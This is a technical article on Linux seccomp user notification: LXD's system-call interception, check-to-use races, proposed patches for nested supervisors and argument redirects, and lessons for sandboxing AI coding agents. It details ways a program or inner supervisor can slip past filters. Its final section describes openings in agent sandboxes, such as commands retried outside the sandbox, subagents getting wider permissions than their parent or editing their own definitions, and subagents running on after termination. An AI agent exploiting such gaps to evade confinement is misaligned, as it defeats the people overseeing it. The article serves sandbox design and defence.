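The last row of the table describes a continue reply, available since Linux 5.5. It makes the kernel run the call as if the filter had allowed it. The reply cannot also contain a result or an error, because the kernel's own handler produces those.

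### Creating a device node for a container

LXD uses these answers to let containers do a few things that the kernel normally blocks. One is creating device nodes, which are special files that represent devices. For example, `/dev/zero` supplies an endless stream of zero bytes, and `/dev/mem` gives access to physical memory.

A program in an LXD container may appear to be the superuser, with every capability, but only within the container's user namespace. When the program tries to create a device node, the kernel checks its privileges in the initial user namespace, where it has none. A container that could create `/dev/mem` could take over the host, so the kernel doesn't let the program create any device nodes, even harmless ones like `/dev/zero`.

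LXD normally provides the standard devices when it starts a container, and an administrator can add others later. But neither helps a program that insists on creating a node itself and stops when it gets an error. For such programs, the administrator can turn on interception of `mknod`, the call that creates device nodes. If a program then tries to create `/my/zero`, the following happens:

1. The program calls `mknod` with the path `/my/zero`, the type "character device" and the device number 1:5, which stands for `/dev/zero`.
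2. The type is a plain number in a register, so the container's filter can read it. The filter refers the call to a supervisor. It allows requests for other types of file, and the kernel handles those as usual.
3. The kernel suspends the call. LXC, the library that LXD uses to run containers, forwards the notification to LXD over a socket.
4. LXD verifies where the request came from and compares the device number with a short list of safe devices. The list has seven standard devices and a marker that one file system uses for deleted files.
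5. Since 1:5 is on the list, LXD creates the node in the container's file system with its own privileges.
6. LXD reports success, and `mknod` returns 0 to the program.

If the program had requested device number 1:1 (`/dev/mem`), LXD would have returned "Operation not permitted". The program would have received the same error without interception, so interception doesn't reduce its access.

Mounting a file system is harder to intercept. The kernel lets containers mount some file systems, such as tmpfs, which keeps files in memory, but not those stored on disks, such as ext4. `mount` receives the file system type as a pointer to text, so a filter can't distinguish ext4 from tmpfs and has to refer both to the supervisor.

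Before continue replies existed, the supervisor had to carry out even the mounts the kernel would have allowed. Brauner (2019), in *seccomp: add SECCOMP_USER_NOTIF_FLAG_CONTINUE*, calls this a "huge security liability". A supervisor with more privileges than the target has to reproduce every restriction on the target. If it misses one, it does something for the target that the target isn't allowed to do. With a continue reply, LXD can mount the ext4 disk itself and leave the tmpfs request to the kernel.

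The supervisor's privileges remain a risk when it carries out a request itself. LXD can mount a disk directly for a container, but the kernel then interprets data that the container may have prepared to crash or attack the host. LXD's *System call interception* recommends direct mounting only for trusted environments. A safer setting redirects the request to FUSE, which lets an ordinary program interpret the disk's data. That program runs with the caller's privileges, and a malicious disk image that exploits a bug in it does not reach the kernel's own file system code.

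Interception can also break calls that used to work. The `setxattr` call attaches a named attribute to a file, but a seccomp filter cannot read the name. The Incus documentation warns that intercepting calls for one attribute may cause calls for others to fail, even if the kernel would have allowed them.

### One listener for all descendants

A listener belongs to a filter, not to the process that installed the filter. Child processes share their parent's filter, so their notifications go to the same listener.

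Suppose process B installs filter F2 and passes its listener to supervisor S. B then forks D, and D forks E. If F2 refers `mount` calls to S, S receives a notification whenever B, D or E calls `mount`. This works even if D and E have no information about S, and they cannot avoid it by starting further processes or execing another program. S tells the callers apart by the thread ID in each notification. If the caller is in a PID namespace (a partition of the system with its own process IDs) that is not visible to S, the ID is 0 and S cannot use it to find the caller's memory.

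Several threads in the supervisor can read from the listener at once, and the kernel gives each notification to only one of them. Having several threads matters when there are many descendants. If S has only one thread and spends ten seconds on a mount for E, a request from B has to wait. A process that makes many intercepted calls can slow down its relatives, and LXD's documentation warns that interception makes it easy to overload the host.

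Any process with a copy of the listener, including the target, can answer notifications. If B kept its copy, one of its threads could send continue replies to calls from its other threads. Fork copies open file descriptors too, so D and E could do the same. B should therefore close its copy once S has one. In Andersen's code, the kernel marks the listener so that B's copy closes when B execs, but this doesn't protect a target that forks without exec.

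### When the supervisor disappears

If the supervisor exits, the filter stays in place. Once the last copy of the listener closes, the kernel wakes all threads waiting for a reply, and their calls fail with ENOSYS ("Function not implemented"). Any later call that the filter refers to the supervisor fails the same way.

The demonstration program in the Linux man-pages shows what happens when a supervisor exits. The target first tries to create the directory `/bye`, which causes the supervisor to return an error and exit. The target then tries to create `/tmp/y`, which the supervisor would have created for it, but `mkdir` fails with ENOSYS because the supervisor is no longer running.

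A crash therefore doesn't let through the calls that the supervisor was handling. However, many programs respond to ENOSYS by trying an older system call, as glibc does with `clone3`. If a filter refers `openat2` to a supervisor but allows the older `openat`, a program might fall back to `openat` after the supervisor crashes and open files without supervision. To prevent this, the filter has to apply the same rule to all calls that do the same job.

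If the supervisor crashes while the target or one of its children still has a forgotten copy of the listener, the kernel does not detect that the supervisor has gone. Calls waiting for the supervisor's decision then hang until a signal interrupts them.

A restarted supervisor cannot attach a new listener to the old filter, because `seccomp()` has no operation for this. Unless another process kept a copy of the listener and can pass it on, someone has to restart the filtered processes. Even with a saved copy, the new supervisor would not receive notifications that the old one had already read.

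If the targets exit first instead, the listener reports end-of-file once the last thread using the filter has gone, as a closed connection would. A supervisor should wait for this condition with a call such as `poll`, because it may wait forever if it only tries to read the next notification, according to the Linux man-pages.

### Interrupted calls

A signal, a short message that notifies a process of an event such as an expired timer, can interrupt a suspended call. By default, the target then runs its signal handler and abandons the call, and the kernel doesn't inform the supervisor.

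This can lead a supervisor to act on the wrong data. Suppose the target calls `mount` and the supervisor reads the notification, but a signal then interrupts the call and the target reuses the memory that held the path. If the supervisor copies the path only after that, it gets whatever is there now and might try to mount it. The second validity check in step 6 catches this. The Linux man-pages say that a supervisor can never safely write into the target's memory, because the target may already be using that memory for something else.

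The check cannot help if the signal arrives after the supervisor has started to act. The supervisor mounts the disk, but its reply fails because no call is waiting for it. If the program has set interrupted calls to restart automatically, as many do, the supervisor then receives a new notification for the same `mount` and has to detect that it has already mounted the disk.

When a supervisor makes a call for the target that can wait a long time, it has to watch for the end of the target's call as well as the event it is waiting for. For example, a supervisor accepting a network connection might otherwise keep waiting, and keep the port occupied, after the target has given up.

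Interruptions became much more common when the Go programming language changed how it switches between tasks. Dhillon explains in *Handle seccomp notification preemption* that Go programs now try to interrupt any system call that has run for more than 10 milliseconds. Mounting a file system or opening a network connection can easily take longer than that.

Linux 5.19 added the flag `SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_WAIT_KILLABLE_RECV`, which the target sets when it installs the filter. Once the supervisor has read a notification, the target ignores all signals except fatal ones until it gets a reply. Signals that arrive before the supervisor reads the notification still interrupt the call. Dhillon (2022), in *seccomp: Add wait_killable semantic to seccomp user notifier*, gives several reasons for this timing. Before the supervisor reads the notification, it hasn't done anything, so abandoning the call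 is harmless and saves work. After that, it may be partway through something it can't easily undo. Some language runtimes also can't free unused memory while a thread is in a system call, so a long queue of calls that non-fatal signals couldn't interrupt might cause trouble.

A slow supervisor makes the target less responsive. In 2018, the kernel developer Oleg Nesterov objected to a similar proposal in a discussion with Andersen because it would let anyone create a process that doesn't react to SIGSTOP, the signal that pauses a process. SIGKILL still works, so an administrator can end a target whose supervisor has stopped answering.

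The flag did not fully work at first. The target began with an ordinary wait. When a signal arrived, the kernel checked whether the supervisor had read the notification, and if so, the target went back to waiting and ignored further non-fatal signals. But the check did not cover a supervisor that had already replied by then, so the kernel treated the call as interrupted even though the supervisor had done the work. Nixdorf corrected the check in *seccomp: Fix a race with WAIT_KILLABLE_RECV if the tracer replies too fast*, and Cook (2025) submitted the fix for Linux 6.18 in *seccomp updates for v6.18-rc1*. Container tools have been slow to adopt the flag. Support in runc (2026) arrived in a release candidate for version 1.5.0.

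### Why a continue reply is not a security check

The Linux man-pages warn against using a supervisor as a more capable filter, for example by having it read file paths and approve some with a continue reply while refusing others. They state that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions".

The reason is the same check-to-use race that keeps filters from following pointers. Suppose a supervisor lets a target open only files in `/tmp`. The target has two threads and runs as a user with permission to read `/home/ann/key`.

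| Time | Event | Path in the target's memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thread 1 calls `openat`, and the kernel suspends it | `/tmp/a` |
| 2 | The supervisor copies the path and approves it | `/tmp/a` |
| 3 | Thread 2 overwrites the path | `/home/ann/key` |
| 4 | The supervisor sends a continue reply | `/home/ann/key` |
| 5 | The kernel resumes the call, reads the path and opens the file | `/home/ann/key` |

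The kernel suspends only the thread that made the call, so thread 2 can run at time 3. The validity check does not catch the change because thread 1 is still waiting in the same call, so the notification is still valid. The supervisor's own copy of the path does not help either, because the kernel reads the original.

An attacker doesn't need precise timing, because thread 2 can keep switching the path back and forth while thread 1 repeats the call until one attempt succeeds. A single-threaded target may also be vulnerable, because another process might share its memory or have permission to write to it.

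Jann Horn reported that the manual needed a warning about this, and Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk added one to *seccomp_unotify.2*. The page also warns that an inner filter with a stricter verdict can suppress the notification.

Reading memory before making a decision protects a supervisor that then works from its own copy, but not one that sends the call back to the kernel. Andersen's original commit message says that a supervisor can avoid the race by reading all the memory it needs before applying its "security policy", and the Linux kernel documentation still gives similar advice. This can seem to contradict the warning, but Andersen wrote the message before continue replies existed, when the supervisor always had to supply the result itself.

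### Uses that remain sound

Whether an answer is safe depends on what the target could gain by changing its memory after the supervisor's check.

| Supervisor's answer | Effect of a later change to the target's memory | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the call | None, because the call never runs | Yes |
| Does the work from its own copy of the arguments | None, because the kernel does not read the target's version | Yes |
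| Continues a call whose arguments are all plain numbers | None, because the arguments are not in memory | Usually |
| Continues a call that the kernel would refuse in any harmful form | The kernel refuses the changed call, or allows something the target could have done anyway | Yes |
| Continues a call that the kernel would allow in a harmful form | The harmful call runs | No |

LXD's handling of `mount` relies on the fourth row. Suppose a program asks for tmpfs, LXD sends a continue reply, and another thread changes the type to ext4. The kernel then checks the program's own privileges and refuses, because containers may not mount ext4. Brauner argued for adding continue replies on the grounds that supervisors exist to get a target past the kernel's restrictions. If the target tricks the supervisor into sending a continue reply, those restrictions still apply.

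The `/tmp` example belongs in the last row, because the kernel allows the target to read `/home/ann/key`. Only the supervisor could have blocked the read, and it no longer can once it has sent a continue reply.

The third row includes "usually" because a plain number, such as a file descriptor, can refer to something that changes. Another thread can make the same descriptor refer to a different file while the supervisor is deciding. A supervisor that approves an operation on descriptor 5 after looking up its file therefore has the same race as one that approves a path.

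A supervisor that does the work itself can still open the wrong file, because the file system can change even though the supervisor's copy of the path cannot. For example, the target could replace a directory in the path with a link to another place. The supervisor can guard against this by opening the file first, checking what it has opened, and only then inserting the descriptor into the target.

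There are therefore two reasonable ways to enforce the `/tmp` rule. The supervisor can open every permitted file itself and never send a continue reply, but this is slower and requires the supervisor to reproduce the target's ordinary permissions correctly. Alternatively, a security module such as Landlock can enforce the rule inside the kernel, where it checks the file the call actually opens. The supervisor can then safely send a continue reply, because the kernel will refuse the call if thread 2 changes the path.

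## Can supervisors be stacked the way filters are?

A thread can have many filters, but only one of them can have an open listener. Software inside a container therefore can't supervise its own programs if the container already has a supervisor. Alexander Mikhalitsyn has proposed kernel patches that would lift this limit. Cong Wang has proposed patches that would let a supervisor approve a call without the risk that the call's arguments change afterwards. Both developers had to prevent an inner supervisor from letting through a call that an outer filter or supervisor would have stopped.

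### One listener per chain

When a thread asks for a listener with a new filter, the kernel first goes through the thread's existing filter chain. If any filter on it has an open listener, the kernel rejects the new filter with the error EBUSY, "Device or resource busy". Suppose process A forks B, and B then wants a listener:

| Who already has a listener | Can B install one? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
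| A, which installed it before forking B | No | B inherited the filter that the listener belongs to. |
| A, which installed it after forking B | Yes | That filter is not on B's chain. |
| C, another child of A | Yes | C's own filters are not on B's chain. |
| Nobody, because A's listener has closed | Yes | The kernel looks only for open listeners. |

Nested containers usually run into the first case. *seccomp listeners for nested containers* (Mikhalitsyn, 2025) gives the example of an outer LXC container whose supervisor handles `mknod`, while the software that runs an inner container needs to intercept `sysinfo`. The two supervisors would never handle the same call, but the kernel still rejects the second listener. Container tools often avoid the error by turning interception off when they detect that they are confined. Programs in the inner container then lose whatever the interception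 provided, such as memory figures that match their own container.

### What an inner supervisor could bypass

In his 2026 talk, Mikhalitsyn says he first thought the limit would be easy to remove. He changed his mind when he noticed continue replies, which let the original call run. These were added after user notification itself. Before that, a supervisor could only supply a result in place of running the call.

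Suppose an outer filter refers `mount` to a supervisor that refuses it. If the kernel accepted a second listener and changed nothing else, a program in the container could get around the refusal:

1. The program installs an inner filter that also refers `mount` to a supervisor, and keeps the new listener.
2. It forks a child, which calls `mount`. Both filters return "notify a supervisor", and the newest filter wins the tie.
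3. The kernel notifies only the inner supervisor, which sends a continue reply.
4. The kernel runs `mount` without consulting the outer supervisor.

To bypass the outer supervisor, the inner one only has to send a continue reply to every notification. This would make the outer supervisor useless if its job is to refuse calls the kernel would allow. It matters less for LXD's supervisor, which mostly does things for a container that the kernel would refuse, so bypassing it gains the container nothing.

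### Asking each supervisor in turn

Mikhalitsyn's patches make the kernel consult every supervisor whose filter asked for a notification:

1. The kernel runs all the filters and finds the strictest verdict, as it does now.
2. If that verdict is "notify a supervisor", the kernel goes through the chain again from the newest filter to the oldest, looking only at the filters that returned it.
3. It notifies the first of these filters' supervisors and waits for a reply.
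4. If the supervisor supplies a result or an error, the target receives it and the original call does not run.
5. If the supervisor sends a continue reply, the kernel notifies the next one further out. It runs the call only after all of them have sent continue replies.

With two supervisors, this gives the following outcomes for a `mount` call:

| Inner supervisor | Outer supervisor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
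| Continue | Continue | The kernel runs the call. |
| Continue | Error | The call fails with the outer supervisor's error. |
| Continue | Mounts the disk and reports success | The target gets the outer supervisor's result. |
| Error or result of its own | Not consulted | The target gets the inner supervisor's answer. |

In the last row, an inner supervisor running inside the container can't bypass the outer one by mounting the disk itself and reporting success. It has inherited the outer filter, so its own `mount` call goes to the outer supervisor.

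Consulting several supervisors does not remove the check-to-use race. Another thread can change a path after the inner supervisor reads it, then change it again after the outer supervisor reads it. The two supervisors may then approve different paths, and the kernel may open a third.

The second pass through the chain adds work only to calls that need a supervisor, which matters because the kernel runs its main filter code so often. Mikhalitsyn (2025), in *[PATCH v1 0/6] seccomp*, first stored the matching filters in a fixed array and allowed at most eight nested listeners, to avoid allocating memory in that code. Ten days later, Mikhalitsyn (2025), in *[PATCH v3 0/7] seccomp*, presented an almost complete rewrite without the array or the limit.

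### An opt-in flag

The patches keep the one-listener limit by default. Mikhalitsyn (2025), in *[PATCH v3 6/7] seccomp*, adds a flag, `SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_ALLOW_NESTED_LISTENERS`, that a process can set when it installs a listener. A newer filter on the same chain can then have a listener too, but only if every older listener on the chain has the flag. The kernel needs to check only the most recent of these, because it would have rejected that listener if any older one lacked the flag.

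In the talk, Mikhalitsyn doubted whether the flag was worth having. Developers would have to change libseccomp, a library many programs use to build filters, and every program that requests a listener without it. A single container manager that didn't use the flag would also block nested listeners for everything inside its containers. He considered nesting safe by design because the kernel consults every supervisor, and thought nesting could perhaps be the default, but he said there were concerns about that and left the question open.

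The case for dropping the flag is fairly good, because an outer supervisor already can't rely on receiving every notification. An inner filter can suppress one by making the call fail.

### What if the outer supervisor has gone?

Closing a listener complicates the rule that every supervisor must agree. Once its last copy closes, the kernel treats the filter as if it had never had a listener, so a process can install a listener, close it and install another without getting EBUSY.

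On current kernels, a crash of the supervisor that refuses `mount` can therefore undo the restriction. After the crash, a program in the container can add its own "notify" filter, which takes precedence over the older one, and the new filter's supervisor can let `mount` proceed by sending a continue reply. An outer filter that itself returned an error for `mount` would not have this weakness.

Mikhalitsyn's series includes a patch that tracks filters with closed listeners. At Cook's suggestion, he now plans to correct the behavior in a separate set of patches before resending the nested-listener series.

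A member of the audience asked why the kernel accepts a filter that can return "notify a supervisor" but has no listener. He argued that the kernel could check for this when a process installs the filter, although it was too late to introduce such a rule. The check would not help if the listener closed later.

### Notifications for calls that another filter denies

Notifications for calls that another filter denies would be useful to gVisor, but nested listeners would not provide them. Andrei Vagin, who works on gVisor at Google, told Mikhalitsyn that the current rule makes seccomp inefficient for gVisor. Mikhalitsyn regards his idea of a second, stricter notify verdict as separate work.

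Another participant questioned whether containers should depend on interception in the long run. A program that needs a privileged mount could request it from a service through a dedicated interface. That would avoid the problem of stacking supervisors, but old programs would not use the interface. Someone in the audience replied that such interfaces would take more than a decade to be adopted, so containers need something for existing programs in the meantime.

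### Giving the kernel arguments that cannot change

Wang's patches deal with the check-to-use race, which makes it unsafe to approve a file path with a continue reply. Their first user would be Sandlock, a sandbox that people also use to confine AI agents.

A cooperative program could avoid the race by setting up memory that it shares with its supervisor and can no longer change. It would have to do this before running any untrusted code. A sandbox that forks and then execs someone else's program can't do this, because exec discards the old memory and the new program is in control from then on.

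Wang's first two designs failed. Wang (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 0/3] seccomp* proposed in May that the kernel copy the arguments and use the copy when the call resumed. This required changing the code that the rest of the kernel uses to read file names. Christian Brauner, who had added continue replies, rejected it the next day as "just not acceptable at all". The second design had the kernel reimplement a short list of system calls.

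Andy Lutomirski then suggested that the kernel install a block of unchangeable memory in the target, without the target's cooperation. Wang had expected this to be hard, but found it much easier than he thought. Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v7 0/8] seccomp*, describes the version of July 24. If a target wants to open `/tmp/a`, it works as follows:

1. The target calls `openat`. The filter refers the call to the supervisor, and the kernel suspends the thread.
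2. The supervisor copies the path from the target's memory and approves it.
3. The supervisor writes the approved path into a memfd, a file that exists only in memory.
4. The kernel makes this file appear in the target's memory as a read-only block, which Wang calls a pin. The target cannot change, move or remove it, and neither can another process that shares the target's memory.
5. The supervisor tells the kernel to resume the call with the path argument pointing to the pin. The kernel first checks that the new pointer and the data it refers to lie entirely inside the pin.
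6. The kernel opens the file. When the call ends, it restores the target's original register values.

A second thread can still overwrite the original path, but the kernel no longer reads it. The call runs in the target with the target's own permissions, so the supervisor doesn't have to reproduce them, as it would if it opened the file itself. But the path can still lead to the wrong file if the target replaces one of the directories in it with a symbolic link.

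The supervisor must request this ability with a new flag when it installs its listener. Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v5 6/7] docs/seccomp* lists several limits. A redirect works only for pointers to data that the kernel reads, and it can't change the system call number or apply to `fork`, `clone` and related calls. The pin disappears when the target execs another program, so the supervisor has to install a new one.

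### How a redirect could get past an outer filter

The minimum rule works only if the call that runs is the one the filters checked. A redirect breaks this condition, as tracers could before Linux 4.8.

Lutomirski raised this problem on June 13, in response to the third version. He imagined a container whose outer filter, like Docker's default one, blocks `unshare`, which creates new namespaces. A program in the container adds a filter that refers an unused call number, 12345, to the program's own supervisor. The program's child makes call 12345, the supervisor redirects the call to `unshare`, and the kernel runs `unshare`.

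In Wang's design, a redirect can change only a call's arguments, so this exact attack would fail. But many outer filters make decisions based on arguments. Suppose an outer filter allows local sockets and refuses internet sockets:

1. The target asks for a local socket. The outer filter allows the call, and an inner filter refers it to the inner supervisor.
2. The inner supervisor replaces the number for "local" with the number for "internet".
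3. The kernel resumes the call and creates an internet socket, although the outer filter would have refused it.

Lutomirski proposed replacing the minimum rule. In his design, the kernel would run the filters one at a time, starting with the newest. If a filter allowed the call, the kernel would go on to the next one. If the filter returned an error, a signal or a kill verdict, the kernel would apply that verdict and stop. If the filter returned "notify a supervisor", the kernel would consult that filter's supervisor and then run the remaining filters on the resulting call.

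Lutomirski's design would be easier to reason about, because each outer filter would check only the call that the inner layers ended up making. But it would weaken an existing guarantee. Today, an outer filter can return "kill the process" for a call that must never go unnoticed, and no inner filter can override it. In his design, an inner filter could return an error first, and the kernel would never run the outer one. He considered that an improvement, since the forbidden call would not run either way. He acknowledged that the change might be a "scary departure" and that filters might have to opt in.

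### Outer filters judge the rewritten call

Wang worried that dropping the minimum rule would break existing filters. He settled on a compromise in which the kernel first combines all the verdicts as it does now. If a supervisor then redirects the call, the kernel shows the rewritten call to the filters outside that supervisor's filter, one after another. Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v7 6/8] seccomp*, specifies what happens for each verdict:

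| Outer filter's verdict on the rewritten call | Effect |
|---|---|
| Allow | The kernel goes on to the next filter. |
| Log | The kernel logs the call and goes on to the next filter. |
| Notify a supervisor | The kernel asks that filter's supervisor. After a continue reply, it goes on to the next filter. Without a supervisor, the call fails with ENOSYS. |
| Trace | The call fails with ENOSYS, even if a tracer is attached. |
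| Fail with an error | The call fails with that error. |
| Trap | The kernel skips the call and sends the signal. |
| Kill the thread or process | The kernel kills it. |

In the socket example, the outer filter now receives a request for an internet socket and blocks it. The kernel never runs the inner filter again, so the supervisor can't receive the same call in a loop. The kernel doesn't show the rewritten call to tracers because they could change it again, and Wang saw no sound way to resume the checks after that.

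The nearest outer filter that doesn't allow the call decides what happens, even if one further out is stricter. If the nearest filter returns an error and the next would kill the process, the call fails with the error and the process survives. The call doesn't run, whichever filter decides.

When a supervisor redirects a call, the kernel does not recheck the call against filters newer than the supervisor's own. The supervisor can therefore change a call into one that a newer, inner filter would have refused. Outer layers keep their authority over inner ones, but a program can't fully rely on its own filter to restrict what an outer supervisor makes it do.

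Wang's patches do not replace Mikhalitsyn's, because the new check applies only after a redirect. After an ordinary continue reply, Wang's code still runs the call without consulting any outer supervisor, so the one-listener limit would remain necessary.

### Should a supervisor be a security boundary?

Lutomirski thought the pinned memory made sense in principle, but he had more objections to redirecting calls. One was that when a signal interrupts a call, the kernel may have to restart it later, and the registers could then hold the supervisor's arguments instead of the target's.

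Wang's solution restores the original registers before the kernel handles the signal. If the call restarts, the filters run again and the supervisor gets a new notification. His first method of scheduling this step made the kernel behave as though a signal was waiting during the whole call, so an interruptible call could restart forever, and he replaced it. He also advises against redirecting calls with complicated restart rules, such as `nanosleep`, which pauses a thread for a set time.

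In late June, Wang briefly considered letting the supervisor name a call that the kernel would run separately with a temporary set of registers. Lutomirski asked what would happen to kernel code that reads the thread's real registers, to tracers and to calls that need restarting. Wang returned to redirects in his next version, two days later, but adopted Lutomirski's suggestion to allow only one listener per chain that can redirect calls, which prevents one redirect from building on another.

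Kees Cook asked what would use the feature and said he would rather not make user notification a security boundary "since there are so many corner cases". Wang answered that Sandlock needs the feature and currently relies on `ptrace`, which is slow.

The review supports Cook's caution. Signals, restarts, tracers, exec and stacked filters each needed special treatment. The July version changes 69 files and adds about 3,000 lines, roughly half of them tests. But a supervisor that must confine an uncooperative program has few good alternatives. Landlock is probably still simpler for rules about file access alone. Wang's patches would matter more for rules that depend on other data in memory, such as the address in a `connect` call.

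### Status in October 2026

Neither series appears to have reached a released kernel. Cook (2026), in *[GIT PULL] seccomp update for v7.1-rc1*, submitted only one change for Linux 7.1, an addition to seccomp's tests. The documentation for that version describes neither nested listeners nor redirects.

The evidence for Linux 7.3, released in October, is less direct. Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More* lists changes to Landlock and AppArmor, another security module, but none to seccomp. An overview like this can omit small changes, but a new way for supervisors to rewrite system calls would be a large change.

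The latest public versions of the two series are Mikhalitsyn's third, from December 2025, and Wang's seventh, from July 2026. On July 7, Wang was still asking Lutomirski whether the new check by outer filters looked right. The next kernel that could include either series is Linux 7.4, which is expected around the end of the year, according to Punto Informatico's *Linux kernel 7.3*.

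## What does add-only filtering teach about constraining AI subagents?

Seccomp can constrain AI agents directly, because the shell commands they run are ordinary processes. When a coding agent runs a test suite, its software forks a process and execs the test runner, which may start a compiler and dozens of helpers. If the software installs a filter before that first exec, all of these programs inherit it.

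A subagent is usually another language model session, not a child process, so it has no seccomp filter chain of its own. The platform that runs the agents has to decide what each subagent may do, and seccomp can serve only as a pattern for the platform's rules.

### Sandlock: a sandbox for an agent's commands

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes the sandbox that prompted Wang's kernel patches. It confines code that no human has reviewed, such as commands written by a model, scripts from package registries and third-party plugins. Wang and Zheng assume this code may be malicious, but they trust the kernel, the supervisor and the agent's own software. Sandlock needs no superuser rights or container image.

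Its main design rule is to let the kernel enforce everything that someone can decide before the program starts, and to use a supervisor only for the rest:

| Rule | Enforced by |
|---|---|
| Which folders a program may read or write | Landlock |
| Which TCP ports it may use | Landlock |
| System calls that it may never make | A seccomp filter |
| Which hosts it may connect to | The supervisor, which makes the connection itself |
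| Which programs it may exec, and with what arguments | The supervisor, which holds the call while it decides |

When the target tries to connect, the supervisor checks its own copy of the address and then uses that copy to connect through a duplicate of the target's socket. Changing the original address after the check therefore has no effect.

The supervisor can't exec a program on the target's behalf, so it has to send a continue reply. This normally allows a race, in which the arguments change after the supervisor checks them but before the kernel uses them. Before replying, Sandlock uses `ptrace` to freeze every thread and process that could change the arguments, and it refuses the call if it can't freeze them. Wang had told kernel developers in early May that Sandlock must either run with privileges or accept the race. The design in the paper avoids that choice by freezing the target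 for exec calls and leaving file path checks to Landlock.

Even a reliable check of exec's arguments has limited value, because an attacker can rename `curl` or write a replacement. Wang and Zheng therefore treat the arguments as a signal that the program has entered a new phase. For example, an agent needs the network to install packages but may not need it to run the tests afterwards. When the test runner starts, the agent's software can tell Sandlock to remove network access for the rest of the run.

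In the paper's tests on one workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a program's start, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a trivial command. The database Redis ran at its normal speed. Supervised network messages took 55 microseconds per round trip instead of 20, but that hardly matters for calls to a language model that take a tenth of a second or more. Sandlock also passed all ten fixed checks of whether it allowed and refused the right actions. This shows that the rules work as intended, but it is little evidence of how well Sandlock resists a skilled attacker.

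### How Codex and Claude Code use seccomp

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its Linux sandbox uses seccomp and bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process its own restricted view of the system. By default, commands can write only to the current workspace and have no network access. Tools such as git, package managers and test runners inherit these limits when Codex starts them.

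Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also uses bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic describes Claude Code's seccomp filter as optional and says it only blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs use to reach services on the same machine. This covers a gap in inheritance, since a service that a command contacts is not the command's descendant and so does not inherit its restrictions. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives a command access to the whole host.

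Seccomp plays a supporting role in both products, as one would expect of a mechanism that can't read file paths. The sandboxes also leave some openings that a filter chain doesn't have:

- In Claude Code, the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it, as do local MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. A sandbox rule that hides a file from shell commands doesn't stop the agent's own Read tool.
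- If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Depending on the permission mode, the user decides, a second model decides, or the command runs without a check. An administrator can turn this retry off.
- If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless a setting tells it to exit instead. Sandlock, by contrast, refuses to run on a kernel that lacks the features it needs.

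The retry is possible because the agent's software stays outside the sandbox and can start an unconfined process at any time. This makes recovery easier but is also useful to an attacker, as with the unfiltered launcher in the earlier examples.

Nesting also causes problems for agent sandboxes. OpenAI warns that Codex's sandbox may not work inside a Docker container that blocks the operations needed to set it up. It suggests turning the inner sandbox off and relying on the container for isolation.

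### Why subagents don't inherit filters

In Claude Code, a subagent has its own instructions, tools and context window (the text the model works from). But it runs in the same operating-system process as its parent session and uses the same sandbox configuration. The model usually runs on the provider's servers.

The kernel therefore cannot distinguish the parent's commands from the subagent's, and a filter on their shared process would restrict both equally. To give the subagent fewer permissions, the agent's software has to record which session made each request and check the request against that session's permissions. The kernel does not ensure that the subagent's permissions stay within the parent's.

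### Can a subagent receive more than its parent?

In current coding agents, it can. The table compares Claude Code and Codex with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent whose permissions *AuthorityLens* (2026) examined.

| Platform | What a subagent starts with | How it can receive more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most of the parent's tools | Its definition can add MCP servers that the parent lacks, or set a looser permission mode |
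| Codex | The parent's sandbox policy | Its definition can override the same settings as a normal session |
| OpenCode | The permissions of its class, with some removed | One class may read `.env` files without asking, although the main "build" agent has to ask |

Files named `.env` often hold passwords and access keys, so the difference in the last row matters.

Claude Code doesn't always give a subagent the stricter of its parent's permission mode and its own. Anthropic explains that if the parent is in the default mode, a subagent can run in a mode that accepts file edits automatically. Since version 2.1.267, it cannot gain the mode that skips most permission checks in this way. But if the parent is already in that mode, Claude Code ignores any stricter mode in the subagent's definition, although limits on the subagent's tools still apply.

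Codex has a similar rule. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, choices the user made during the session override the subagent's definition. These include the `--yolo` option, which turns off the sandbox and approvals. A reviewer subagent defined as read-only could therefore run with full access.

One defense of these rules is that the extra permissions come from a file the user or project supplied, so the parent agent isn't granting permissions it doesn't have. This defense holds only if the agent can't change the file. Claude Code picks up edits to subagent definitions within seconds, so a command that could edit them might create a more powerful subagent. Claude Code's sandbox blocks shell commands from writing to the directories that hold these definitions, and Codex makes its own configuration folder read-only. Claude Code also ignores permission modes and MCP servers in definitions that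 come with plugins.

### Inheritance by default

Linux copies a process's filters to its child before the child runs its first instruction. An agent platform would similarly have to apply a parent agent's limits to every new session before it starts work, including sessions that run in the background, start on a schedule or use another company's service. If the platform missed one way of starting a session, subagents started that way would run without the inherited limits. In Claude Code, for instance, a background session runs in its own process, and its commands run in a sandbox only if that session's settings enable one.

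Users' instructions are even easier to lose. *MasDrift* (2026) notes that a subagent may learn its task without learning what the user ruled out. The paper cites a case from July 2026 in which a user asked a Codex agent to clean up one project directory. OpenAI traced the incident to an agent with access to the whole file system, which the user's request had not authorized.

Copying all the parent's permissions isn't ideal either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a subagent assigned to summarize documents should not inherit permission to write. Seccomp has the same weakness, because a child can do everything its parent can until someone adds another filter. A platform needs to treat inherited permissions as an upper limit and choose a smaller set for each task.

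The platform can also limit further delegation. By default, Codex lets an agent start subagents but does not let those subagents start their own, much as a seccomp filter can prevent a process from forking.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that subagents may keep running unnoticed after someone terminates the agent that started them. A process with a seccomp filter can also outlive its parent, but the filter still applies to it. An agent platform would need limits that persist in the same way and a stop signal that reaches every subagent.

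### Enforcement outside the agent

A process can't edit its filter because the filter is in the kernel. To match this, a platform has to check each tool call in code that the model can't change, and keep the rules where the agent's tools can't modify them.

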